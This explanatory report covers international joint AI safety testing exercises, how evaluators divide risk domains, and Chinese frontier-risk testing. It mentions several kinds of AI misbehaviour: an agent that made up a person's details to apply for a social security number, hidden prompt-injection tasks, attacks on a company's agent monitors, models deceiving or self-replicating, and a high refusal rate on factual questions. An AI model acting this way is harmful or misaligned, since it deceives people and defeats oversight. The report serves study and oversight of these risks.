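Singapore and Japan led the second exercise, which tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts in five categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get round safeguards (*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026). The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

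Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages and had another AI model score the answers. Each institute then had people check the scores for the languages it knew. Australia and Japan also repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

The automated scores looked fairly similar across languages. But human reviewers found errors in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). A shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, because the automated judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese (18.9% of cases), followed by Telugu (15.0%), as Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues report in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). In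 Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a disclaimer and then some of the harmful instructions.

Britain led a separate test of Mistral Large's hacking ability. It used Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, and about 13,000 prompts from a French government test, and ran each one ten times. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. The institutes agreed on their instructions to the model beforehand and used the same British software, Inspect, to avoid the confusion of the pilot. This shortened the review afterwards. The institutes warned readers not to treat either set of results as a judgement on whether a model was safe to release.

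### July 2025: who tested the agents

The third exercise covered AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants, not including the United States. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* mentions ten countries, but it covers both exercises. The United States had contributed to the hacking analysis in February, so the figures are consistent. Ten members took part in the second exercise and nine in the third.

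Seah and colleagues don't explain why the American institute, CAISI, was absent. It may be because Howard Lutnick reorganised the institute around the time of the exercise. The participants still used a version of Cybench that CAISI had built.

Sources also disagree about who led. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) adds Japan to the leaders. The evaluation report names only Singapore and Britain, and the detailed record of who did what supports it:

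| Institute | Data leakage and fraud | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led, ran the main tests, wrote the scoring guides | No role named |
| Britain | No role named | Led and ran tests |
| Australia | Checked the English scores, proposed measures, translated and scored | Ran tests, analysed records |
| EU AI Office | No role named | Ran tests, analysed records |
| France | Contributed tasks, tried another model and scoring prompt, translated and scored | No role named |
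| South Korea | Checked the English scores, varied the settings, translated and scored | Analysed records |
| Japan | Checked the English scores, translated and scored | No role named |
| Canada | Translated and scored Farsi | Analysed records |
| Kenya | Wrote ten fraud tasks, translated and scored Kiswahili | Analysed records |

### Data leakage and fraud

For this test, the institutes ran 156 tasks in English and eight other languages, or 1,404 in all, though UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives the total as about 1,500. Many of the tasks came from existing public tests. All the tools were simulated, so an agent couldn't move real money or leak real data.

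The tasks were of three kinds:

- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passes if it refuses.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page contains a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passes if the hidden instruction doesn't succeed.
- The user makes a harmless request that is vague or easy to handle unsafely. For example, one of the tweets the agent has to post contains a password. The agent passes if it leaves the password out or, when a request is unclear, asks a question.

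Model A, the larger of the two, passed about 46% of tasks on average across languages, and Model B passed about 23%. In English, the two together passed about 40%. The best results in the February exercise reached about 99%, but that exercise tested conversations instead of agents and used different models and topics.

The 40% figure doesn't show how often agents did harm, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or by using its tools incorrectly. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The French team thought an overall pass rate was extremely difficult to interpret and recommended a separate rate for each kind of task.

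A pass can also be misleading. On data leakage, Model B did 8 percentage points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team, which checked the Farsi results, suspected that the model was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi rather than more careful. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

The results also call for caution because the institutes ran each task only once per model and language, so a difference of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks. Some translations broke the tools, for example when a name appeared in one form in the task and another in the tool. Some agents also seemed to detect that they were in a simulation. One made up a person's details and applied for an American social security number in that name, while describing this as an exercise.

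#### Automated judges

Two other models judged the agents' behaviour. Model C's verdicts differed from those of human reviewers in about 23% of cases, and Model D's in about 28%. Disagreement was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

The judges were usually too lenient. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In others, an agent started a harmful task, then paused to ask a question. Some judges passed this because the agent hadn't finished, but people counted it as a failure because the agent had partly complied.

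The human verdicts weren't perfectly reliable either. Reviewers disagreed, for instance, about whether an agent should send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. The institutes kept the judges' verdicts off the main scoring sheet to avoid influencing the reviewers, a precaution they had added after the February exercise.

South Korea's team tested what else affected the results. It varied Model A's temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and found no significant difference. It also tested several open models in different sizes. The larger ones generally passed more often, but one large model did worse on fraud than its smaller version. The team couldn't tell whether the larger model was less safe or the judges had made mistakes.

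### Hacking tests and their settings

Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open models, E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. The agents had ten attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of words that models process) per attempt. The institutes then changed one setting at a time:

| Setting | Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
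| Temperature | Values from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high values; Model F barely changed |
| Token limit | Raised from 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost none |
| Instructions | Two alternative versions | No significant effect |
| Tools | Removed either the Python tool or the command-line tools | No significant effect |

UK AISI's summary and the full report's list of key findings mix up the models in the temperature result. They attribute the decline to Model F, but the detailed analysis shows that it was Model E's. The error doesn't affect the practical advice, which is to try out settings on a few tasks for each model before running the full test.

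The choice of test affected the success rate far more than any of these settings did. Under one set of conditions, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode but only 10.5% on Cybench. If a government used only one of these tests, its view of how dangerous the model was could depend heavily on which one it chose.

Two of the results are weaker than they look. When the testers removed a tool, they left the underlying software installed, so the agents found easy ways to keep using it. Extra tokens didn't help, mainly because the models used them badly. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but it often repeated a plan that had already failed. A more capable agent might use the extra tokens to solve the problem, and Seah and colleagues warn that a low token limit could then hide what it can do.

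Repeated attempts mattered more, because on Intercode Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 57% of the tasks, and Model E did so on 49%. One attempt per task would have been a poor measure of what either model could do. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so a tester with a limited budget could have stopped after five.

#### Faults in the test environment

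Problems with the test setup contributed to some failures. In one task, the agent had to download a file, but the test computer couldn't reach the website, even though the researchers could open the file in an ordinary browser. Both models failed that task in all ten attempts. In another, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail.

The researchers searched the Intercode records for phrases that suggested such faults. These phrases appeared in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's.

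The suspected faults were common enough to cast doubt on which model was better. Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and Model F in 56.5%, in runs with slightly different settings from those the researchers searched for faults. By a rough calculation, if every attempt with a suspected fault had otherwise succeeded, the rates would have been about 72% and 74%, putting Model F ahead. The real effect was probably smaller, because the agents could have solved these tasks in other ways and some attempts would have failed anyway.

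### A new name and written guidance

Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and changed the network's name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology attributes the change to the group's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names that year.

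The new mandate is also narrower. The agenda at the 2024 launch included the risks of AI-generated content and risk assessments for advanced systems. The network now concentrates on how to measure what AI systems can do.

In February 2026 the network published a list of points its members agreed on, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. Evaluators should also read some of the agents' records even when money is short, report how uncertain their results are, and consider other languages and cultures. Many of these points reflect problems the institutes ran into during the joint tests.

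Members and companies also left open whether every test needs an account of how the ability it measures could lead to harm, how much to publish about dangerous abilities, and what evaluators should prioritise when they can't test everything. The last question matters most for dividing up the work.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published more detailed advice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, for independent evaluators who run existing tests and score them automatically. The guidance recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets: a handful for trying things out, typically 70–80% for adjusting instructions and settings, and the rest for the final score. Otherwise an evaluator may tune the instructions to suit particular questions and overestimate the model. It also recommends small trial runs and checking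 a sample of the automated scores against human judgement.

The guidance excludes a great deal:

- how to build a new test or interpret its results
- tests of agents
- attacks on safeguards
- tests of a model's propensities
- assessments that need an expert in the subject
- human uplift studies
- "open-world" evaluations, an emerging approach that uses real-world tasks

Many of the most informative tests of 2026 fall under these exclusions, including UK AISI's Zero Energy and supply-chain tests. The network expects some of the advice to also apply to agents and refers readers to other sources, including METR, for the rest. It may cover the excluded subjects later.

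The network doesn't seem to have held a fourth exercise. Adan and colleagues had found none by October 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes the closest follow-up, a smaller project by Singapore and South Korea. The third exercise had shown that agents can mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them, so the two countries' institutes studied this with 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee.

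### The case for agreeing on methods first

Countries can specialise only if they trust one another's results. In the pilot, three capable teams initially disagreed about how well a public model did school maths, so it would have been premature for one of them to rely on another's secret test for biological weapons risk.

Public tests and open models were a sensible place to start because the institutes could share everything and didn't need access to secrets or to an unreleased model. Outside experts had recommended something similar before the launch. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggested that members work towards common standards and choose topics on which they could achieve more together than separately.

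The exercises also led to a limited division of labour. Native speakers caught scoring errors that a single institute would probably have missed, Kenya added fraud tasks that reflected risks in its region, and Singapore coordinated the language work in both of the later exercises. But these were roles within a project, and the reports don't record any institute giving up a risk domain because another had agreed to cover it. The tests didn't cover biological weapons or loss of control.

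Shared methods also have a drawback, because institutes that use the same software, instructions and automated judge can make the same mistakes. They would benefit from agreeing on how to report and check their work while still designing some tests separately. The pilot's reading scores show why separate designs help, since the three approaches together revealed more about the model than any one did alone.

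An institute can also take part in a joint test without being able to run one alone. Adan and colleagues examined each member's role and found that the leaders always ran the models themselves. They found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises. Kenya's tasks ran on Singapore's platform and used Singapore's scoring system, which was among the least reliable in Kiswahili. The reports may leave out some work, and both countries may have preferred these roles. But if the network asks Kenya to take charge of a risk, Kenya will need its own access to models and computing power, which joint testing hasn't clearly provided. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access and lead at least one part of the next exercise.

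## How do evaluators agree on who covers what?

Evaluators mostly don't agree on who covers what. Government institutes, developers and independent evaluators have made many agreements, but these cover methods, findings, software or money. Risk domains have gone to particular testers mainly where someone had the authority to assign them or was paying for the tests. President Biden's 2024 memorandum divided domains among American agencies, and the European Commission bought tests from contractors one risk at a time. Testers who have no authority over one another choose their own work and adjust to what the others do. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said its future role would depend partly on whether governments wanted to run audits themselves and on how well other evaluators did this work.

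### Agreements between two institutes

The British and American governments agreed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), their institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluation methods, infrastructure and processes, and to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. The published summary doesn't mention any risk domain.

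The institutes also intended to share information about all their activities, as far as national laws and contracts allowed. Contracts matter because an institute gets an unreleased model under an agreement with the developer, which may restrict what the institute can tell others.

The two institutes tested models together in 2024. But the memorandum states what they intend to do without obliging them to do it, and it didn't prevent the reported White House request in 2026 to withhold new American models from UK AISI.

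### What developers share

Developers coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 it announced an agreement that lets companies share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes:

- weaknesses in models, such as new ways to get round safeguards
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to gain unauthorised access to a model
- "capabilities of concern", which include abilities related to CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy

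By February 2026, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance on reducing risks from prompts about cybersecurity and biology that could serve good or harmful ends. It planned to try sharing information with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers.

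This agreement names domains, and the Forum also has separate workstreams for biology, cyber and nuclear risks. The domains determine what members may tell each other, but they don't commit one company to test for nuclear risks and another for biology. Each company would probably still want to test its own model, since a rival's results don't show what that model can do.

The Forum also helps pay for tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) says that its partnership with the AI Safety Fund allocated more than $10 million to research, including the Virology Capability Test. OpenAI and SecureBio both used this 322-question test on GPT-6 Astra. Once it had been developed, later users didn't have to find virologists to write and check hundreds of questions.

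### One expensive study for many users

Sharing saves even more when a study involves people working in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports a randomised trial with 153 novices. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet, and both attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from genetic material.

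Only 5.2% of the people with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the core of the process. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but even this could have been due to chance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 may have helped a little, but the trial was too small to rule out no effect or a slight disadvantage.

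Any developer or government worried about novices making biological weapons can use this result. But it is much harder to apply to the models of late 2026, and no comparable trial of those models seems to have appeared. Every developer would benefit from a new trial, so each has some reason to wait for someone else to fund it.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring its founding members together and provide the first capital. The fund could pay for a trial that no single company wants to finance. Its managers would have to choose which trial to run first, and would therefore set priorities among risks.

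### Shared conditions and shared software

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, has endorsed placing evaluators inside developers and set minimum conditions for this to be credible, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Common conditions could stop a developer from looking for whichever evaluator demands the least, but they don't determine which evaluator should study which risk.

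Shared software also reduces duplication. UK AISI's Inspect, which government institutes used in their second joint exercise, is open-source, so another team can rerun a test without rewriting it. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, runs the NIST AI Consortium, which it says will have six task groups on measurement and evaluation. Both efforts help evaluators use similar methods, whichever risks they choose to test for.

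### When OpenAI and Anthropic swapped models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results in August. Anthropic examined whether OpenAI's models flattered users, tried to preserve themselves or helped with misuse. OpenAI examined whether Anthropic's models followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts or schemed. Each company relaxed some external safeguards for the other's tests.

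The exchange showed differences that neither company would have found by comparing its models with its own earlier ones. In OpenAI's tests for made-up facts, for example, Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

Both companies used tests from their own alignment work, so they shared access and results but didn't divide the testing between them. Each still had to test its own models for the same problems. The exchange was a pilot, and it gave neither company the right to test the other's future models.

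### What Britain and America could tell the Network

An institute is more likely to leave a domain to another evaluator if it can see that evaluator's findings. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a framework for what the British and American institutes could share with the Network. Neither government has adopted the proposal as policy.

The framework asks two questions about each kind of information. Does it contain a company's secrets? If it leaked, could it help someone build more capable AI or endanger national security? If both answers are no, the institutes should share it. If either answer is a clear yes, they should keep it from the Network for now, though they might give it to a trusted ally. They should decide unclear cases one at a time. This produces three tiers:

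| Tier | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Lessons about running an institute, research agendas, standards for evaluation and risk management, definitions of AI incidents, software such as Inspect |
| "Gray area" | Early research, forecasts of risks and abilities, detailed test methods, results for models that are already public |
| "High trust" | Results for unreleased models, access to those models, model weights and other company secrets, reports of cyber incidents at developers |

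The tiers sort information by type rather than by risk domain, so a biological test doesn't automatically belong in the most restricted tier. Thurnherr places detailed test methods in the middle tier but notes that results on some topics may be much more sensitive than results on others. Under the second question, a method for extracting weapons instructions from a model would probably move up to the most restricted tier because a criminal could use it, while a test of whether a chatbot flatters its users could move to a less restricted one.

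The most restricted tier includes the information an institute would most need to rely on another institute's test before a model's release. The same results move to the middle tier once the model is public, too late to influence the release. Thurnherr's reasons for this caution include that institutes depend on developers, who could stop cooperating if an institute shared their secrets with a large group. Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely.

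But research agendas are in the least restricted tier, and Thurnherr suggests sharing them partly to reduce unnecessary duplication. Institutes could therefore tell each other which domains they plan to work on without revealing dangerous results. Secrecy helps explain why they don't rely on one another's weapons tests, but it does little to justify the lack of a shared list of plans.

The framework also assumes that the British and American institutes both know more than the other members, which Thurnherr warned could change. In September 2026, UK AISI itself had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 and would have needed an American tester to share results about an unreleased or restricted model.

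### Laws that create work for auditors

American states have begun to create formal roles for outside testers. Many of the new laws refer to independent verification organisations (IVOs), which check whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, compare the main laws and bills:

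| Measure | Status | What it creates | Risks it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | Catastrophic risks |
| California SB 813 | Passed in September 2026 | An official designation for IVOs | Safety and risk in general |
| California AB 1405 | Passed in September 2026 | A register of AI auditors, who must join by 2029 | Not specified |
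| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026 | A pilot with up to five approved IVOs | Risks and harms set by the state |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced in December 2025 | A voluntary licence for IVOs | Whatever risks the IVO chooses |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Assessments of large developers every six months | Catastrophic risks |

None of these measures, as Kalkar and colleagues describe them, divides risk domains among auditors. The Illinois law comes closest to guaranteeing outside scrutiny of serious risks, because the other measures that have become law don't require developers to hire anyone. But the audit clause that Charnock and colleagues quote concerns whether the company complies with the law's own requirements. Those requirements include publishing a framework that explains how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor might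 therefore confirm that a company followed its framework without running a new test for biological weapons risks. The developer also hires the auditor, who must be competent and financially independent.

The Californian laws mainly make it easier to find and check evaluators. To be designated under SB 813, an organisation has to show expertise, independence and documented methods. An official could use a list of approved organisations to find out who could test for cyber risks, but not whether anyone had done so for a particular model. Under AB 1405, the state will likewise list auditors but not the audits they carry out.

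According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill that would let the government act if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. The bill covers only harms that could kill at least 50 people or cost $1 billion. A law like this would give developers a strong reason to pay attention to tests for those three risks, but would do little to draw their attention to tests for emotional dependence. Kalkar and colleagues object to letting developers' priorities shape the whole field in this way.

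### The Accord and evaluators inside companies

The White House Accord of September 2026 adds another voluntary role for outsiders. Its commitments describe how a company should manage risk through internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but they don't assign particular risks to particular auditors. Kalkar and colleagues think the Accord endorses letting companies choose and pay their own evaluators. They compare this to the way banks could shop around for credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

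Two trials preceded the developers' promises to place evaluators inside their companies. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI followed in the summer. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to continuing assessments of this kind. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised evaluators employee-like access too.

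These promises are about access. Charnock and colleagues make a more detailed proposal for what the evaluators should examine, starting with three areas:

- whether the company's monitors notice and report harmful behaviour by its internal agents
- what restrictions the company places on those agents, and whether the agents can get round them
- whether models remain aligned throughout development

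All three concern the risks of AI that a company uses internally. Charnock and colleagues chose them because they are urgent, hard to assess from outside and practical to start on now. The choice also suits the evaluators who already do this work. A biosecurity specialist might gain less from working in a developer's office, since the hardest part of a human uplift study is running the laboratory and recruiting volunteers.

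Charnock and colleagues want the work to expand to areas such as the security of model weights, which they expect may require several organisations. They recommend continuous assessments with public reports at least every three months. If a company published these reports, other evaluators could see which areas nobody had examined and offer to cover them.

In October 2026, METR published a review of the high-stakes misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. If other specialists reviewed the remaining sections, a company could get a full outside review without finding one organisation that understands every risk. But the company would then decide how to divide the work, and it could leave out a section it didn't want reviewed.

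Anthropic also chose the consultancy Accenture as a partner to build a larger evaluation practice. This could help with the shortage of staff, but it will broaden coverage only if the new staff work on risks that METR and its peers don't.

### Why nobody assigns the domains

Competition makes it hard for developers to divide the work. A company that relied on a rival to build its cyber tests would have to trust that rival to build good ones and share them promptly. The company might also reveal its plans by explaining what it needed tested. The Frontier Model Forum addresses part of this problem by using secure channels that protect intellectual property.

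The Forum's channels also have to comply with antitrust law, which limits how competitors can cooperate. Exchanging jailbreaks is easier to defend than agreeing on prices or release dates. If two companies that sell hacking tests agreed to stay out of each other's specialty, the agreement might look like an illegal division of the market, even if they wanted to cover more risks. A public body that assigned the work through open bids would probably have fewer antitrust problems.

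National interests limit how much testing governments will leave to each other, and the dispute over British access shows that even close allies may not be able to count on a foreign institute. American testers can't expect early access to Chinese models. Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) argues that the United States should be able to assess these models within days of release, which would mean keeping tests ready in every domain it cares about.

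Nobody has authority over all three groups of testers. The Network can't instruct METR, and METR can't require OpenAI to give a biology specialist access to its models. Because developers control access, an official could assign a risk to the best-qualified evaluator and the test might still not happen. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who test models without permission may lose access or face legal threats.

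### Proposals for a central list or a central fund

Scale AI suggests that the US government define the risk domains and assign each one to outside evaluators. Government experts would interpret the results, and developers would provide early access under agreements like those CAISI already has. The plan would probably bring work to Scale. Scale says the plan needs no new agency or law, but without a law developers could still decline to provide early access.

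*An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations* proposes a more ambitious plan, in which an international consortium would set priorities and delegate evaluations. It identifies "suboptimal allocation of effort" as one of the field's problems, along with too few kinds of evaluator and races to the bottom. The consortium would supply the missing authority, but only if states agreed to grant it, and secrecy would still limit what the consortium could see in the weapons domains.

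Brundage and colleagues prefer to organise the auditors through a non-profit "auditor of auditors", whose standards a government would approve, and through accreditation with endorsements for particular specialisms. Individual audits could focus on one domain as long as the field covered everything, from misuse and unintended behaviour to information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. An accreditation body could see from its endorsements if, for example, no auditor specialised in addiction, but it would need money or legal power to do much about it.

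The proposal by Kalkar and colleagues includes both. Companies would have to pay into a common fund, and an administrator independent of them would choose evaluators for each job:

1. Lawmakers decide which uses of AI are risky enough to require an outside evaluation.
2. Evaluators with the right designation submit a plan that states the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need.
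3. The administrator first rules out plans that lack the necessary expertise or security, then compares costs. It rotates the work or holds a competition where several evaluators qualify.
4. The company can object if an evaluator has a conflict of interest or lacks qualifications, but it can't choose a friendlier one.
5. The evaluator receives payment for completing agreed stages of the work, regardless of the result.

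The fund would have separate money for repeating tests, responding to incidents, developing methods and helping new evaluators enter the field. It would also publish overall findings without identifying companies. Of these proposals, this one has the most detailed plan for assigning and paying evaluators to fill gaps in coverage. But most of the institutions it needs don't exist yet, and lawmakers would have to force companies to pay. Kalkar and her co-authors work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, some of which could benefit from a fund that pays for more kinds of testing.

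A register of evaluations would be a smaller step. Evaluators could record which model and domain they are testing, roughly how deeply, and when they expect to finish, but leave out sensitive methods and results. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that developers register certain safety tests with the government in advance, which would supply part of this information. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record their plans before testing, mainly so that nobody can quietly change the question afterwards. Anyone comparing these records could also see, for example, that five groups planned to test a model for hacking and none for manipulation.

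A register wouldn't make anyone fill the gap. It could also be misleading if testers listed a light automated test as full coverage, or if classified work made a heavily tested domain look untested. These problems seem manageable, for example if officials kept a confidential section of the register for weapons tests and testers stated in every entry how thorough their work was.

### Objections to central allocation

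Thurnherr warns that avoiding all duplication could create a research "monoculture", in which everyone relies on the same methods and makes the same mistakes. The configuration error at Irregular affected four developers even though no central planner had assigned the work, and a planner who favoured the most experienced firm could make such dependence more common. Thurnherr adds that a shared strategy becomes harder to change once several organisations have built their plans around it.

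Whoever allocates the work also has to decide which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluators and developers' staff often share social networks and views on AI risk, so a central body drawn from this group might keep funding tests for catastrophes and neglect everyday harms. A body under political control could have different biases. The US government dropped civil rights from its institute's instructions after a change of president, and an allocator that answered to the White House might do the same across the whole field.

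These biases remain when everyone chooses for themselves what to work on, because developers and a few large funders already decide much of what gets tested. But a researcher who fails to convince one foundation to fund work on a neglected risk can try another, whereas if one body assigned all the work, its refusal might be final.

Assigning tests centrally is easier to defend for the first test in a domain than for later ones. A fund could commission one competent evaluation of each serious risk, then let a second group propose a different method. Kalkar and colleagues' plan allows for this by reserving money for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block.

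## How does Chinese risk testing compare with Western testing?

Chinese researchers test for most of the dangerous abilities that concern Western testers, including hacking, help with biological weapons and loss of control. The Chinese government's requirements put more weight on what models say, especially about politics. China isn't a member of the international network of institutes and didn't take part in its joint tests, so any comparison depends on what each side publishes.

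### Who tests in China

China's closest equivalent to UK AISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its emergence pivotal for how China governs frontier AI, though they expect domestic obstacles and geopolitical tension to test it. Other organisations do most of the testing that reaches the public:

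| Organisation | What it is | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | A research laboratory | Seven frontier risks, from hacking to self-replication |
| Concordia AI | A social enterprise that works on AI safety | Cyber, biological and chemical risks and loss of control, in models from 15 developers |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | A state-linked research institute | Coding models, harmful content, resistance to attack |
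| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | A research institute | Frontier risks, with a benchmark it built alongside the Chinese Academy of Sciences |

The Beijing institute's benchmark is the subject of Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety Bench*.

Chinese developers and evaluators often work together. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI jointly wrote a framework for managing frontier risks, and in November 2026 Concordia published a companion for open models with Zhipu (now Z.AI), which develops the GLM models. Concordia may therefore be rating models from a company that helps it write risk-management frameworks. Western evaluators with several roles at one developer face the same difficulty.

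Chinese developers have also begun to say more about safety. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported on how DeepSeek deals with agents that cheat to earn rewards, a new safety department at ByteDance, and efforts to curb hacking with Moonshot's Kimi models.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests

The laboratory's first report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between agents. For each risk, the laboratory places a model in a green, yellow or red zone. Crossing the yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards, and crossing the red line is unacceptable. In July 2025 no model crossed a red line. Some reasoning models were in the yellow zone for self-replication or deception, but no model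 crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research.

In version 1.5 of the report, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated five risk areas and left out biology, chemistry and collusion. They list 13 models available by the end of January 2026. Eight come from Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu but not DeepSeek, and five come from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

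#### Hacking

The laboratory tests hacking in two ways. One uses Cybench, the same public tasks that the international network chose for its joint exercises. The other is PACEbench, which now has 32 simulated environments in four groups:

- 17 contain a single machine with a known real-world flaw.
- Seven contain several machines. Some of these environments include machines without a flaw, so the agent has to work out which ones to attack.
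- Five require the agent to break into one machine and use it to reach others.
- Three protect the target with an up-to-date firewall for web applications.

An agent gets five attempts at each challenge and needs to succeed only once. The overall score is a weighted average of the success rates in the four groups:

Score = 0.2A + 0.3B + 0.3C + 0.2D

A stands for single machines, B for several machines, C for chains of machines and D for defended targets. These are some of the results:

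| Model | A | B | C | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.190 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.410 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.166 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.470 | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.153 |
| Grok-4 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |

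The second group is the most useful addition. In many hacking tests, the model can assume that its target has a flaw. Gemini-3-Pro did well in that situation, but its success rate fell by about two thirds when it had to find the right machine.

The report contradicts itself on the defended targets. Its text says that no model got past a firewall, but its table lists one success each for three models. If the text is right, Claude's score should be about 0.27 and MiniMax's about 0.09, though the ranking of the ten models tested would stay the same. The scores for chains are not all multiples of 0.2, as they would be if the five challenges were marked pass or fail, so the laboratory probably gave partial credit.

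Liu and colleagues concluded that agents couldn't carry out a long attack from start to finish. That conclusion no longer holds for the best models, since GPT-6 Astra later took over UK AISI's simulated company network in every run it completed.

#### Persuasion

The laboratory's 2025 work included experiments in which people discussed nine controversial topics with a model. For the new edition, the researchers had ten models try to change the opinions of another AI model. They counted any shift in the intended direction as a success, which is a low bar. Success rates ranged from 82.2% to 98.8%. In a separate test, the models tried to manipulate how another model voted, with success rates of 65.3% to 94.4%.

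ByteDance's Doubao had the lowest success rate at changing opinions and the highest at manipulating votes. A single score for "persuasion" could therefore be misleading. It's also unclear how far either result applies to people, because a chatbot trained to be agreeable may give in more easily than a human would.

The laboratory also tried to make models harder to manipulate. It trained two small Qwen models on 9,566 records of human behaviour, with added reasoning about how people resist persuasion. This reduced the average shift in the models' opinions by 62% and 49%. But the training doesn't stop a model from manipulating people, which is the risk that the EU's Code of Practice asks developers to assess.

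#### Deception, AI research and self-replication

In the deception tests, the researchers found that training models on data with as little as 1–5% flawed examples was enough to make them dishonest about unrelated subjects. This matters to any company that trains models on more text than it can fully check.

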